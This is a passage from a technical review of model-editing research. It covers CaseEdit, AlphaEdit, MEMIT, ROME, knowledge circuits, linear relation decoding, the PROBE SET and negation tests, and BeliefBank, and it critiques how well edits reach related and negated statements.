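In *CaseEdit*, Varun Reddy and Yen-Ling Kuo take a different approach, in which the person or household using a model decides what counts as correct. In a lactose-free home, for example, "milk" may mean almond or oat milk. They want small models that run on home devices to learn such things without a reminder in every prompt. Their dataset imitates these household habits in four steps:

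1. They take an object and its usual use, property or place from an extended version of ATOMIC. A butter knife, for example, is for spreading.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, suggests an unusual place in the home to find the object, such as a garage toolbox.
3. GPT-4o-mini then suggests a new use, property or place to match, such as tightening flathead screws.
4. Finally, it writes four test questions, each with five answer options.

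This produced 900 edits and 3,600 questions. The questions for the butter knife show what each test is meant to measure.

| Test | Question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | What do I use my butter knife for? | Whether the model gives the new answer |
| Generalization | What can I use to tighten a screw? | Whether the edit works from another angle |
| Locality | What is a chef's knife used for? | Whether a similar object stays the same |
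| Portability | I lost my butter knife, what can I use instead? | Whether the model can reason from the edit |

The options are meant to be the old answer, the new one and three unrelated distractors. This suits the reliability question but not the generalization question, whose answer should be an object, because the old and new answers are both uses. A screwdriver would also be a better answer to the generalization question than a butter knife, even in this household.

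The best editor in the tests was AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024. MEMIT balances new pairs against old ones, so an edit can slightly change what the layer returns for old keys. AlphaEdit instead restricts the weight change Δ so that

ΔK₀ = 0

where K₀ holds the old keys, as before. Any change that meets this condition leaves the old outputs exactly as they were. The permitted changes are those that act only in the null space, the directions that no old key uses.

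Suppose all the old keys point along (0, 1), and the editor wants to change the output for the key (0.6, 0.8) by 2. To leave the old keys' outputs unchanged, Δ can act only on the first component, so it has to be about (3.33, 0). This also changes the output for (0.8, 0.6), which isn't among the old keys, by about 2.67, more than the edited key's output changes. If the key to edit were (0, 1) itself, no permitted change could affect its output. In a real network, the old keys have at least a small component in almost every direction, so AlphaEdit treats the least used directions as free, and the protection is only approximate.

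Reddy and Kuo made 50 edits one after another, mainly using LLaMA 3.2 3B, though they mention an 8-billion-parameter model in one passage. They also measured the average probability that the model gave the new answer after 1 edit and after 100. MEND, the fourth editor in the table, uses a separate network to predict the weight changes.

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability | Probability after 1 edit | Probability after 100 edits |
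|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| MEMIT | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| ROME | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| MEND | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT is smallest on locality, the property that its null-space constraint is supposed to protect. The gap is 0.01, or half a question out of 50. The probabilities are better evidence for AlphaEdit, because it kept more of its effect as edits accumulated. Even so, the new answer's probability never averaged more than 0.40, and random guessing among five options would give 0.20. After 100 edits, MEMIT had fallen almost back to 0.20. The paper also gives the unedited model a score of zero on all four tests, including locality, where an unedited model should do well. Readers can therefore use the table to compare editors, but not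 to measure how much knowledge the edits preserved.

*CaseEdit* lets the user decide which answer is correct, but it still allows only one answer at a time. A butter knife used to tighten screws can also spread butter, yet the test counts only the new use as correct. Teaching a model that apples are green at the expense of red creates the same problem. The households are also imaginary, and GPT-4o-mini invented their habits. Reddy and Kuo list the lack of large-scale human evaluation as a limitation. They did not compare editing with fine-tuning or with retrieving stored notes when relevant, though retrieval may be a simpler way to remember one family's habits.

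Real users can also be mistaken or malicious, and members of one household can disagree. Hase and colleagues point out that editing tests don't distinguish between changes a model should accept and false ones it should resist. A model can safely accept a user's preference about milk, but it should reject a user's claim that a cleaning product is safe to drink. A user's instruction also doesn't determine what else should change. If "milk" means oat milk in one kitchen, the model still has to work out whether that applies to a guest's coffee, a cake recipe or the shopping list.

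## Whether commonsense is stored more diffusely than facts

The two main tracing studies of commonsense differ on which weights to change. Gupta and colleagues recommend editing a few early MLP layers, while Huang, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* that commonsense is more dispersed than facts and needs wider edits.

"Dispersed" can mean several things here, and each calls for a different editor. The knowledge behind a single judgment may be spread over many layers, in which case an editor may need to change many layers at once. It may be spread over both attention and MLP components, in which case the editor may need to change attention weights too. Or each item may have a compact location that differs from the next item's, in which case the editor may need to choose layers separately for each edit.

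An average over items doesn't show whether each item's knowledge is spread across layers or stored in a location that varies between items. Suppose four items are traced in a model with four layers. If every item has an effect of 0.1 in every layer, the average map shows 0.1 everywhere. The map is the same if each item has an effect of 0.4 in only one layer and no two items share a layer.

Most of the evidence from free-text tracing is about how locations vary between items. Huang and colleagues recorded only the three highest-scoring layers for each of their 2,300 items, so the scatter in the resulting maps can't show that any one item uses many layers. Only their maps of a few single prompts provide evidence about that. The most direct evidence about attention is that their editor, DEM, lost only 1.8 points of efficacy without its attention edits. The GPT-2 maps are averages over statements,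 so they show a typical location but not how much it varies.

Facts also vary in location. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J for their 2023 study of localization and editing, and many had their strongest effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

### What a fair comparison would need

The two commonsense studies differ in almost every respect that could affect a tracing map.

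| | Gupta and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model traced | GPT-2 Large and XL | Not named |
| Training before tracing | Fine-tuned on labeled statements | None mentioned |
| Items | Short statements about events | Everyday events and their consequences |
| Target | True or False | A phrase |
| Measure | Probability regained | Similarity to the target, rated by two models |
| Summary | Average over statements | Top three layers for each item |

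Differences in the target outputs alone could explain much of the disagreement. A classifier always outputs one of the same two words, so its later layers can process every statement in much the same way. A model that generates text may have to write "live happily ever after" for one item and the name of a room for another, so the most important layers may differ.

A fair comparison would trace facts and commonsense in the same model, without task-specific training, using answers of similar length. An experimenter could pair "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The color of a banana is", since both have a natural one-word answer. When several answers are acceptable, as with the color of an apple, the experimenter could add up their probabilities.

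The comparison should also account for the probability the model assigned to each answer before noise was added. Suppose noise lowers the probability of a fact from 0.9 to 0.1 and of a commonsense answer from 0.3 to 0.1. If restoring a state recovers half of each loss, its effect is 0.4 for the fact and 0.1 for the commonsense answer, so the commonsense map looks fainter. Dividing each effect by the total loss, as Hase and colleagues did for facts, gives 0.5 for both.

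Gupta and colleagues found that plausibility effects peaked earlier than Meng and colleagues had found for facts, but the plausibility results came from a classifier fine-tuned to label statements true or false, and the facts were completions in an unmodified model. Researchers could test whether this matters by fine-tuning one classifier on both factual statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and commonsense statements, such as "Soil absorbs oil", then tracing both. If facts also peaked early in the classifier, the difference would come from the task.

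### Facts and everyday relations in the same model

Two projects have measured both commonsense and factual knowledge with one method in one model. They cover everyday relations, such as the color of a fruit, but not whether an event could happen.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the part of a network that a model needs to answer questions about a given relation. They treated each MLP and each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) as a node, and each route from one node's output to another node's input as an edge. They then removed edges one at a time by setting their contribution to zero, and calculated

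S = log(probability of the answer with the edge) − log(probability without it)

If removing an edge lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.49, S is about 0.02. If it lowers the probability to 0.25, S is about 0.69. They discarded edges with S below a threshold and called what remained a knowledge circuit. They tested the circuit by running it alone and checking whether the right answer was among its ten most probable tokens.

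The table shows their results for GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model. The last column covers validation items that the full model answered correctly by the same top-ten standard.

| Relation | Kind | Edges | Answers the circuit recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and its category | Commonsense | 102 | 68% |
| Fruit and its inside color | Commonsense | 433 | 20% |
| Occupation and workplace | Commonsense | 422 | 70% |
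| Country and capital | Fact | 451 | 100% |
| Landmark and country | Fact | 278 | 60% |
| Country and language | Fact | 329 | 100% |
| Person and native language | Fact | 92 | 76% |

The commonsense circuits have 319 edges on average and the factual ones 288, a small difference compared with the range within each group. By this measure, commonsense needs about as much of the network as facts do.

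However, the commonsense circuits recover fewer answers, 53% on average compared with 84% for the factual circuits. Most of that gap comes from fruit colors. On a separate set of fruits, the full model had the right color in its top ten 93% of the time and the circuit only 13%. We might expect this if many edges each contributed a little, because the search would discard every edge whose own contribution fell below the threshold. But fruit color is only one of the three commonsense relations, and the circuits for the other two recover more than the landmarks circuit does.

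The edge counts also don't show how many layers a circuit spans, since even a small circuit can run from the first layer to the last. Yao and colleagues built one circuit for each relation, so their results can't show whether the model uses different layers for bananas and limes either.

The circuits are more informative about attention. In the circuit for "The official language of France is", one attention head in layer 14 carries information from "France" to the end of the prompt. Another head in the same layer responds to the words for the relation and favors tokens such as "language". The MLP in layer 17 combines these contributions, and "French" becomes the most probable token. Attention heads in later layers then strengthen that prediction. Recalling even a textbook fact therefore depends on both attention and MLPs, so finding that commonsense does too wouldn't distinguish it from facts.

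How concentrated the knowledge is also depends on the model. Yao and colleagues found that it was spread over several layers in GPT-2 Medium and Large, but that the important components were more concentrated in TinyLLAMA, a small model with a newer design.

Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a single linear formula can replace the part of the network that finds the answer. For each relation, they approximated the model's computation as

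o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the hidden state at the subject's last token in a chosen layer, and o is the final state from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix W and the vector b are estimated from eight examples, using the rate at which o changes with small changes in s. The constant β corrects for a tendency to underestimate the size of the change. For the colors of fruit, the same W and b must turn the state for "banana" into "yellow" and the state for "lime" into "green".

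"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" covers 47 relations in GPT-J, including 26 factual and 8 commonsense ones. For 48% of the relations, a linear formula gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. The formula did poorly on a commonsense relation, matching tools with the tasks they perform, and worse on a factual one, matching companies with their chief executives. No linear method tested reproduced more than 6% of the model's answers about chief executives, although GPT-J could name the right person for 69 companies.

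Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the set of possible names may be too large for the model to encode linearly in one layer, so it may use a more complicated process over several layers. If so, facts about named people and companies are the strongest candidates in their data for knowledge spread over layers. The number of possible answers may matter more than whether the knowledge is commonsense or factual. This is tentative, because GPT-J answered only 219 commonsense examples correctly, compared with 4,652 factual ones.

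The best layer also varied with the relation and the wording. For the sport that an athlete plays, the formula worked well from layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. When the prompt put the sport directly after the athlete's name, the later layers worked too. Hernandez and colleagues think that the later layers drop information about the subject when the model has to predict some other word next. The layer where an experimenter finds a piece of knowledge can therefore change with the layout of the sentence, which is another reason not to compare a short factual prompt with a long one about PersonX.

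GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J are old models, so these results may not hold for current ones. Research on both methods has continued. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) tracks knowledge circuits as a model continues training, and *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) studies linear decoding.

### World knowledge or a link to True and False

For plausibility itself, the best evidence from models without task-specific training comes from *Is This Just Fantasy?*, which covered 11 models from four families. It used pairs of sentences, such as one about baking a cake in an oven and one about baking it in a freezer. For each pair, it subtracted the hidden state at the end of one sentence from the hidden state at the end of the other. Averaging these differences over many pairs gives a direction, and a new sentence's position along that direction indicates its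 category.

The directions were found using sentences from *Shades of Zero*, then tested on three other datasets with different kinds of impossible or nonsensical events. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or outperformed sentence probability for every pair of categories tested. Smaller models, including all four sizes of GPT-2, did considerably worse.

The directions also captured differences of degree. In one test, a simple statistical model predicted the share of people who would call an event possible, using either the positions along three directions or the sentence's probability. The data used to fit the model excluded people's answers for the event being predicted. The figures below are for Gemma 2 9B.

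| Someone is about to stay awake for | People who say it's possible | Predicted from directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Each direction comes from one layer and one token position. So in larger models, a good deal of information about plausibility is present at a single layer and position, without any training on the words True and False. But that doesn't show how many layers produced the information. A later state looks the same whether one layer adds a full unit along the direction or ten layers add a tenth each. There is also no comparison with facts about named entities.

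Gupta and colleagues traced models below the 2-billion-parameter threshold, which fits their finding of no pattern before fine-tuning. The maps they made after fine-tuning may partly reflect what it added, including the link to the words True and False.

GPT-2 XL's 77% accuracy on PEP3k after fine-tuning doesn't show how much it knew about events, because a small classifier that Wang, Durrett and Erk built from word vectors alone reached 68%. The two figures come from different splits, so the comparison is rough, but a model may be able to get 18 of the 27 points above chance by knowing little more than which words go together.

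The model's state at "soil" is the same whatever words follow, so a strong effect there can show that the model depends on information about soil, but not that it has stored a judgment about soil and oil. In both GPT-2 models, the effect on PEP3k peaked at layers 4 to 8 for the subject and verb, and at layer 12 for the object, where the state can reflect the whole event. That would make sense if the model first processes each word and then combines them.

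Restoring an early state at the corrupted word also nearly undoes the noise, so any task that depends on the word should show some early effect. A useful control would be to fine-tune the same model on an arbitrary rule, such as answering True for one random list of subjects and False for another. If the early MLP layers mattered just as much for this rule, the pattern would reflect how the network processes words rather than where it stores commonsense knowledge.

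In a larger model, researchers could also check whether an edit that switches the answer for "Soil absorbs oil" to True moves the sentence's state toward the possible end of the direction. If it does, the edit has probably changed how the model represents the event. If it doesn't, the edit has probably changed only the link between that representation and the label. For now, the GPT-2 maps are better evidence that early layers supply information the classifier needs than that they store a plausibility judgment.

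### Whether an edit has to match the location

Even if commonsense is stored more diffusely than facts, this would matter for editing only if edits work best where tracing finds the knowledge. Results from Hase and colleagues (2023) suggest that, for facts, they don't. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 of GPT-J and more than 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. At layer 6, edit success had a slight negative correlation (−0.13) with the strength of the tracing effect there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

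These scores are so high that tracing could explain little more. Since editing works at nearly every layer, the 94.7% of variation explained by the choice of layer may mostly reflect the contrast between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues also tried tasks where tracing had more room to help: erasing facts, strengthening facts the model already got right, and training the model to give the right answer even when noise obscured the subject. Across all their tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing results were most clearly related to editing success in the noisy-subject task, which closely imitates tracing but has little practical use.

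Hase and colleagues' explanation is that an edit can override information from other layers. Suppose a model's layers together add 2 points to the score for "Paris" and nothing to the score for "Rome". An edit that adds 3 points to "Rome" changes the answer, even if the edited layer contributed nothing to "Paris". In real models, layers also transform what earlier layers pass on, so the scores don't simply add up. Hase and colleagues leave the details to later work.

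Yao and colleagues compared a model's circuits before and after using ROME to make it name Intel as the maker of a controller. Before the edit, an attention head in layer 15 copied the word "controller" from the subject position. After the edit, the same head copied "Intel" from that position. They suggest that such edits add a signal to the existing circuit without changing what the model has stored. The signal also affected another answer, as the edited model named Intel when asked who created Windows Server.

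Later editing research supports a limited role for location. The edits to facts in *Capability Localization* also worked about equally well outside ROME's usual layer. The successful 2026 editor for mathematical and physical rules used tracing only to choose layers for a whole class of statements, which is easier to defend than using it to choose where to edit each one.

Hase and colleagues caution that other kinds of knowledge might behave differently from facts, and the evidence on plausibility knowledge is thin. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues got their best object edit on PEP3k from layers well before the tracing peak, which fits the pattern for facts. However, their candidate layers for PEP3k all came from roughly the first 14 of the model's 48, so they couldn't tell whether a late edit would have worked as well. A proper test would edit the same statements at layers throughout the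 network and compare the results with each statement's tracing map.

If edits to commonsense also work by overriding the original information, an editor can correct an answer without finding everything that produced it. That information may then remain in layers the edit didn't change, and a question that uses a synonym could still produce the old answer.

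## Whether a corrected judgment reaches related statements

After an edit, a model could accept "Soil absorbs oil" but still reject "Dirt absorbs oil". The repair scores on PEP3k and 20Q don't measure this, so Gupta and colleagues built a second test, the PROBE SET, which pairs each corrected statement with related ones on which the model's judgment should change and others on which it shouldn't. The results date from 2023 and cover only GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL.

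### Neighbors, paraphrases and reasons

The PROBE SET starts from the statements in the edit sets that both models got wrong, 265 from PEP3k and 381 from 20Q. GPT-3 wrote up to five variations of each kind for every statement, plus a chain of two reasons. For "Soil absorbs oil", which PEP3k labels True, they include these:

| Kind | Examples | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbors that shouldn't change | Rocks absorbs oil; Soil absorbs fire | The same answer as before the edit |
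| Neighbors that should change | Dirt absorbs oil; Soil consumes oil; Soil absorbs grease | The label of the edited statement |
| Paraphrases | Ground takes in oil; Dirt soaks up oil | The label of the edited statement |
| Reasons | Oil is liquid, so it spreads over surface; Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil | True |

Gupta and colleagues cleaned the output and checked some examples by hand, but doubtful items remain. 20Q labels "Furnishings make noise" False, so a model is scored as correct if it rejects the paraphrase "Furniture can be noisy". "Tree was used to hit a ball" counts as a paraphrase of "Tree kick ball", though it describes a different event.

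The model's earlier answers on the neighbors that shouldn't change may have been wrong. GPT-2 XL wrongly accepted "Tree kick ball", so it may well have accepted "House kick ball" too. An edit that made it reject both would have corrected both answers but lost a point for changing the second.

The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL in percent. The "should change" column averages five scores: three for neighbors (with a new subject, verb or object), one for paraphrases and one for reasons.

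| Dataset and method | Efficacy | Should change | Reasons alone | Shouldn't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEP3k, no edit | 0 | 26.51 | 31.13 | 100 |
| PEP3k, repair fine-tuning, early stopping | 39.63 | 41.22 | 55.66 | 77.09 |
| PEP3k, repair fine-tuning, fixed epochs | 99.62 | 77.75 | 62.26 | 25.89 |
| PEP3k, edit at subject | 72.08 | 45.40 | 35.85 | 72.68 |
| PEP3k, edit at verb | 87.92 | 46.28 | 31.13 | 58.15 |
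| PEP3k, edit at object | 75.47 | 43.69 | 34.72 | 57.96 |
| 20Q, no edit | 0 | 32.05 | 39.38 | 100 |
| 20Q, repair fine-tuning, early stopping | 21.52 | 36.32 | 35.41 | 86.95 |
| 20Q, repair fine-tuning, fixed epochs | 79.27 | 59.43 | 40.72 | 38.37 |
| 20Q, edit at subject | 61.94 | 48.09 | 37.93 | 79.11 |
| 20Q, edit at verb | 35.70 | 37.64 | 37.80 | 86.69 |
| 20Q, edit at object | 72.18 | 49.16 | 41.90 | 84.25 |

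The verb edit, which had the best repair score on PEP3k, corrects 87.92% of the edited statements but is much less reliable on related ones. The average score on statements whose judgments should change rises from 26.51% to 46.28%, but more than 40% of the answers that should stay the same also change. Paraphrases improve very little, from 445 of 1,323 correct before the edit to 495 after it.

A high score on the statements that should change means little by itself. A method that reversed every answer the unedited model gives on PEP3k would turn each of the five scores into 100 minus its old value, for an average of 73.49%. It would also correct every edited statement, but it would score zero on the answers that should stay the same. Repair fine-tuning with fixed epochs comes close to this.

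Gupta and colleagues conclude that editing gives balanced improvements, while fine-tuning trades one kind of success for the other. The 20Q results support them. The object edit scores about 13 points higher than fine-tuning with early stopping on statements that should change, and only about 3 points lower on those that shouldn't. On PEP3k, the verb edit gains 5 points on the first measure and loses 19 on the second, although it corrects more than twice as many of the targeted errors. In GPT-2 Large, the same kind of edit changes more than half of the PEP3k answers it should leave alone. (The paper prints an average of 53.34% unchanged, but its two component scores, 44.15% and 48.06%, average 46.1%.)

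Of the statements in the PROBE SET, the reasons come closest to testing understanding. On PEP3k, the verb edit leaves their score unchanged at 165 of 530. But the unedited model accepts less than a third of these supposedly true sentences, and guessing would give half. The sentences are longer and more varied than the short statements used in base fine-tuning, so the model may be reacting to unfamiliar wording. Fine-tuning raises the score to 295 or 330, but this could mean that the model has learned something about subjects such as soil or that it now answers True more readily. Adding false reasons, such as "Soil is waterproof", would distinguish the two. On 20Q, no method changes the score by more than 4 points.

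### Why a synonym can undo the repair

The separate scores for each kind of neighbor show a clearer pattern than the averages. These are for GPT-2 XL on PEP3k:

| Edit at | New subject, should change | New verb, should change | New object, should change | New subject, shouldn't change | New object, shouldn't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.01 | 23.45 | 23.30 | 100 | 100 |
| Subject | 27.75 | 56.83 | 58.67 | 81.21 | 64.15 |
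| Verb | 57.36 | 34.47 | 71.05 | 59.24 | 57.06 |
| Object | 57.52 | 54.35 | 27.86 | 58.11 | 57.82 |

Gupta and colleagues note that the score is low when the replaced word is the one they edited, but they don't explain why. The following explanation is an inference from their scores and from how MEMIT works.

A subject edit is tied to the key at "soil", so it applies fully to every statement that begins with "soil". It applies to "Dirt absorbs oil" only to the extent that the keys for "dirt" and "soil" overlap. Replacing the subject with a similar word therefore loses most of the repair, and the score is 27.75%, compared with 21.01% before the edit. Replacing the verb or the object keeps much more of the repair, with scores of 56.83% and 58.67%, respectively.

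The side effects fit the same account. After a subject edit, 64.15% of answers stay the same for statements where only the object is unrelated, compared with 81.21% for statements with an unrelated subject. The edited model also seems to distinguish little between similar and unrelated objects. With a similar object, the share of right answers rises by 35 percentage points, and with an unrelated object, 36% of answers change. The 35-point rise is a net gain, so the edit may change more answers about similar objects than that figure suggests, but it clearly also changes many answers that it shouldn't.

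The subject synonyms fail only when the edit is at the subject, so poor synonyms can't explain the pattern. GPT-3 generated some odd ones, as in "Appurtenances make noise", but the same synonyms score about 57% when the edit is at the verb or object.

The pattern holds beyond this table. Gupta and colleagues report twelve combinations of model, dataset and edited word, and in all twelve the lowest of the three scores comes from replacing the edited word. All four subject edits disturb other statements about the same subject more than statements about a different one. An object edit should do the opposite, and three of the four do. For example, on 20Q, GPT-2 XL keeps 92.26% of its answers when the object is unrelated and 76.24% when the subject is. The explanation doesn't account for the fourth, the object edit in the table above, where the scores are 57.82% and 58.11% respectively.

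At the verb and object, the key could in principle also reflect the earlier words. But most of the edits are in the first few layers, where the state at "oil" may still carry mainly the word "oil" and little about what absorbs it. This would explain why object edits also change many answers about rocks. For verb edits, the most useful test would replace the verb with an unrelated one, as in "Soil repels oil", but the PROBE SET has no such statements.

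Research on facts supports the importance of the key. The random texts that ROME and MEMIT average over, 50 of them in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), prepare the key for different text before the subject, but not for a different word in its place. *Everything is Editable* (2024) moved the edit from the subject's last token to the last token of the question:

| Method and place of edit | Original question | Paraphrased question |
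|---|---|---|
| ROME, subject | 77.90 | 68.40 |
| ROME, end of question | 44.10 | 23.60 |
| MEMIT, subject | 74.80 | 64.30 |
| MEMIT, end of question | 37.60 | 27.10 |

ROME's score on paraphrases is 88% of its score on the original questions when the edit is at the subject, but only 54% when it is at the end. A paraphrase of a question about Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, nearly always keeps her name, and so keeps the key, but a paraphrase of "Soil absorbs oil" can easily replace "soil" with "dirt" or "ground". Methods that generalize well on facts may therefore do so partly because names have few synonyms.

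Shared keys cause another problem when one batch contains several edits with the same subject. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) shows that MEMIT then asks a layer to return two different values for one key, which seriously weakens the edits. Suppose the editor wants to raise an output by 2 for "Soil absorbs oil" and lower it by 2 for "Soil absorbs fire". With the key k at "soil" in both, the term RKᵀ in MEMIT's formula is

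2kᵀ − 2kᵀ = 0

so the weight change Δ is zero and the edit corrects neither statement. In practice the targets are long vectors, which won't cancel so neatly. But this kind of conflict is likely on PEP3k, where the same nouns appear in both odd and ordinary events.

Researchers were slow to test whether factual edits damage other statements about the same subject. The usual specificity test repeats the question with a different subject, which is the easier case for a subject edit. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) added prompts about other properties of the edited subject, and *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) studied several edits to one subject together. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still lists dependence on the subject among the field's unsolved problems.

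### Affirmed and negated facts

If an edit acts at the subject, it can't take account of a "not" that comes later. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this with facts. One edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother language from French to English. They asked the edited model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", which shouldn't end in "English". They also made the opposite edit, to "is not English", and repeated the prompts with and without "not".

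The tests covered nine editors, including MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit, on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each editor made 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. The table gives MEMIT's results on Llama 3. The four middle columns show how often the model's output exactly matched the edit's target, such as "English". High scores are good in the first and third of these columns and bad in the second and fourth. For the last column, the model judged whether a statement of the new fact was true.

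| Dataset | Affirmed edit, affirmed query | Affirmed edit, negated query | Negated edit, negated query | Negated edit, affirmed query | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 | 64.4 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 | 60.9 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 | 32.8 |

On three of the four datasets, a model edited with a statement such as "Darrieux's language is English" usually also outputs the negation, that her language is not English. A model edited with the negation usually answers "English" when asked what her language is. The other editors produced similar results on Llama 3. Results on Qwen were more mixed, but generally worse on true/false questions. After MEMIT's edits on Multi-Counterfact, Qwen gave the new answer 93.4% of the time but labeled it true only 37.3% of the time.

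Liu and colleagues compare this to adversarial attacks, in which a small change to a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon, though it still looks like a panda. An editor likewise searches for a small change that produces the wanted output. Its examples include cases where the output should be "English" but none where it shouldn't, so it may only connect "Darrieux" with "English". Liu and colleagues believe this problem is inherent in the approach, because nothing makes an edit at one decisive point depend on the rest of the sentence.

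The paper's claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong for the evidence. On Wiki-Counterfact, only 4% to 8% of Llama's answers to negated queries after affirmed edits repeat the target. The paper's discussion also says that such errors are usually more common on this dataset than on the others, but its table shows the opposite.

More seriously, they don't report how the unedited models handle negated queries. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models repeat the same answer under negation in 37% to 71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. They explain that the models process negation by suppressing the original answer, which still comes out if the suppression is too weak. After an edit that makes "English" a very strong answer, a model could therefore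 fail the negated query even if it had learned the fact properly.

Yoon and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover the negated edits, where the final query contains no "not", but an explanation based on the key does. The key comes from "Darrieux", before the model has read "is" or "is not", and both edits are computed by finding a change there that makes "English" more likely. They may therefore change the weights in much the same way.

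Ordinary training can have a similar weakness. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) describe "negation neglect," in which models trained on claims labeled as fictional learn them as if they were true. They argue that training favors representing a claim as true, and that solutions that include the negation are unstable under further training. Liu and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, so their results can't show that weight editors are worse than fine-tuning in this respect.

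Shortcuts may not be the only cause of the low true/false results. The query tells the model to act as a strict fact-checker, which is a different format from the sentence used for the edit. The scoring also lowers the result somewhat, because it excludes statements that the model called true both before and after the edit but keeps those it called true before and false after. Even so, the drop from 93.4% to 37.3% is too large to dismiss, and it matters because a user who asks whether something is true expects the same knowledge to apply.

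No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) tested one possible remedy, writing negated statements into a model with AlphaEdit. This improved results on negated text only slightly, and on one test set it worsened results on the original, affirmative text. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* lists superficial editing, where a model's output changes but its knowledge may not, as an open problem.

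### A prediction for plausibility labels

The negation experiments used facts about named people and things, so they did not directly test commonsense knowledge. But the shortcut explanation can be tested on MEMIT_CSK, whose edits have True or False as their target. If a subject edit mainly connects "soil" with "True", the edited model should accept both "Soil can absorb oil" and "Soil can't absorb oil".

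The wording of such a test matters because "The man didn't swallow a paintball" is just as plausible as "The man swallowed a paintball", so a model can reasonably accept both. Only a statement that the event can't happen contradicts the edit. The PROBE SET doesn't pair events with statements that they can't happen, although such pairs would be easy to write and would need no new human labels.

The prediction is strongest for subject edits, because "soil" comes before "can't". An edit at "absorb" or "oil" could use the negation, if the state there carries it in such early layers. Comparing edits at the three words would therefore help test both the key-based and the shortcut-based explanations. The unedited classifier would also need to be tested the same way, since GPT-2 may handle "can't" badly even without an edit.

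### Keeping beliefs consistent outside the weights

An older approach corrects the model's answers afterward, without changing its weights. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stores a model's yes/no answers in a separate memory, each with the model's confidence in it. It adds rules linking the answers, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", each with a penalty for breaking it. Reversing one of the model's answers also carries a penalty, equal to the model's confidence in that answer. A solver then looks for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty.

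Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that a pine is a plant, 0.9 that it is a tree and 0.7 that it is a vertebrate. Three rules each carry a penalty of 1: trees are plants, plants aren't vertebrates, and vertebrates aren't plants.

| Change | Cost of reversed answers | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Pine is not a vertebrate | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Pine is not a plant | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
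| Pine is neither a plant nor a tree | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

The solver labels the pine as not a vertebrate. This example comes from Kassner and colleagues, but its numbers are invented. Their full system used 2,612 rules, mostly adapted from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. They tested it on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, using answers from Macaw, a question-answering model.

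The system could also add the model's earlier answers to a question. Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when the question included the statement that swallows are not fish. In the table, consistency is the share of rules the system satisfies, counting only rules whose condition it judges true.

| Method | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
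| With relevant reminders | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |

Using both raised F1 slightly further, to 86.6. Part of the gain in accuracy comes from how the statements were labeled. Annotators labeled only some of them by hand, and Kassner and colleagues used the same rules to work out the other labels. Making the answers obey the rules therefore tends to make them match the labels, even if the rules are wrong about some animals.

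In a small experiment that resembles an edit, a person corrected every wrong belief in the memory, about six on average, after the first tenth of the questions, and the system then continued with the solver. The final F1 and consistency each rose by another 2 points, not counting the corrected beliefs. The corrections therefore reached related statements, and the rules make it possible to trace how.

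The solver can also spread mistakes. Macaw correctly answered that a rat isn't a cat, but the solver reversed this because rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak rules together outweighed a strong one. Reminders can spread mistakes too. An early wrong answer that a poodle isn't a mammal led the model to answer that a poodle isn't a dog.

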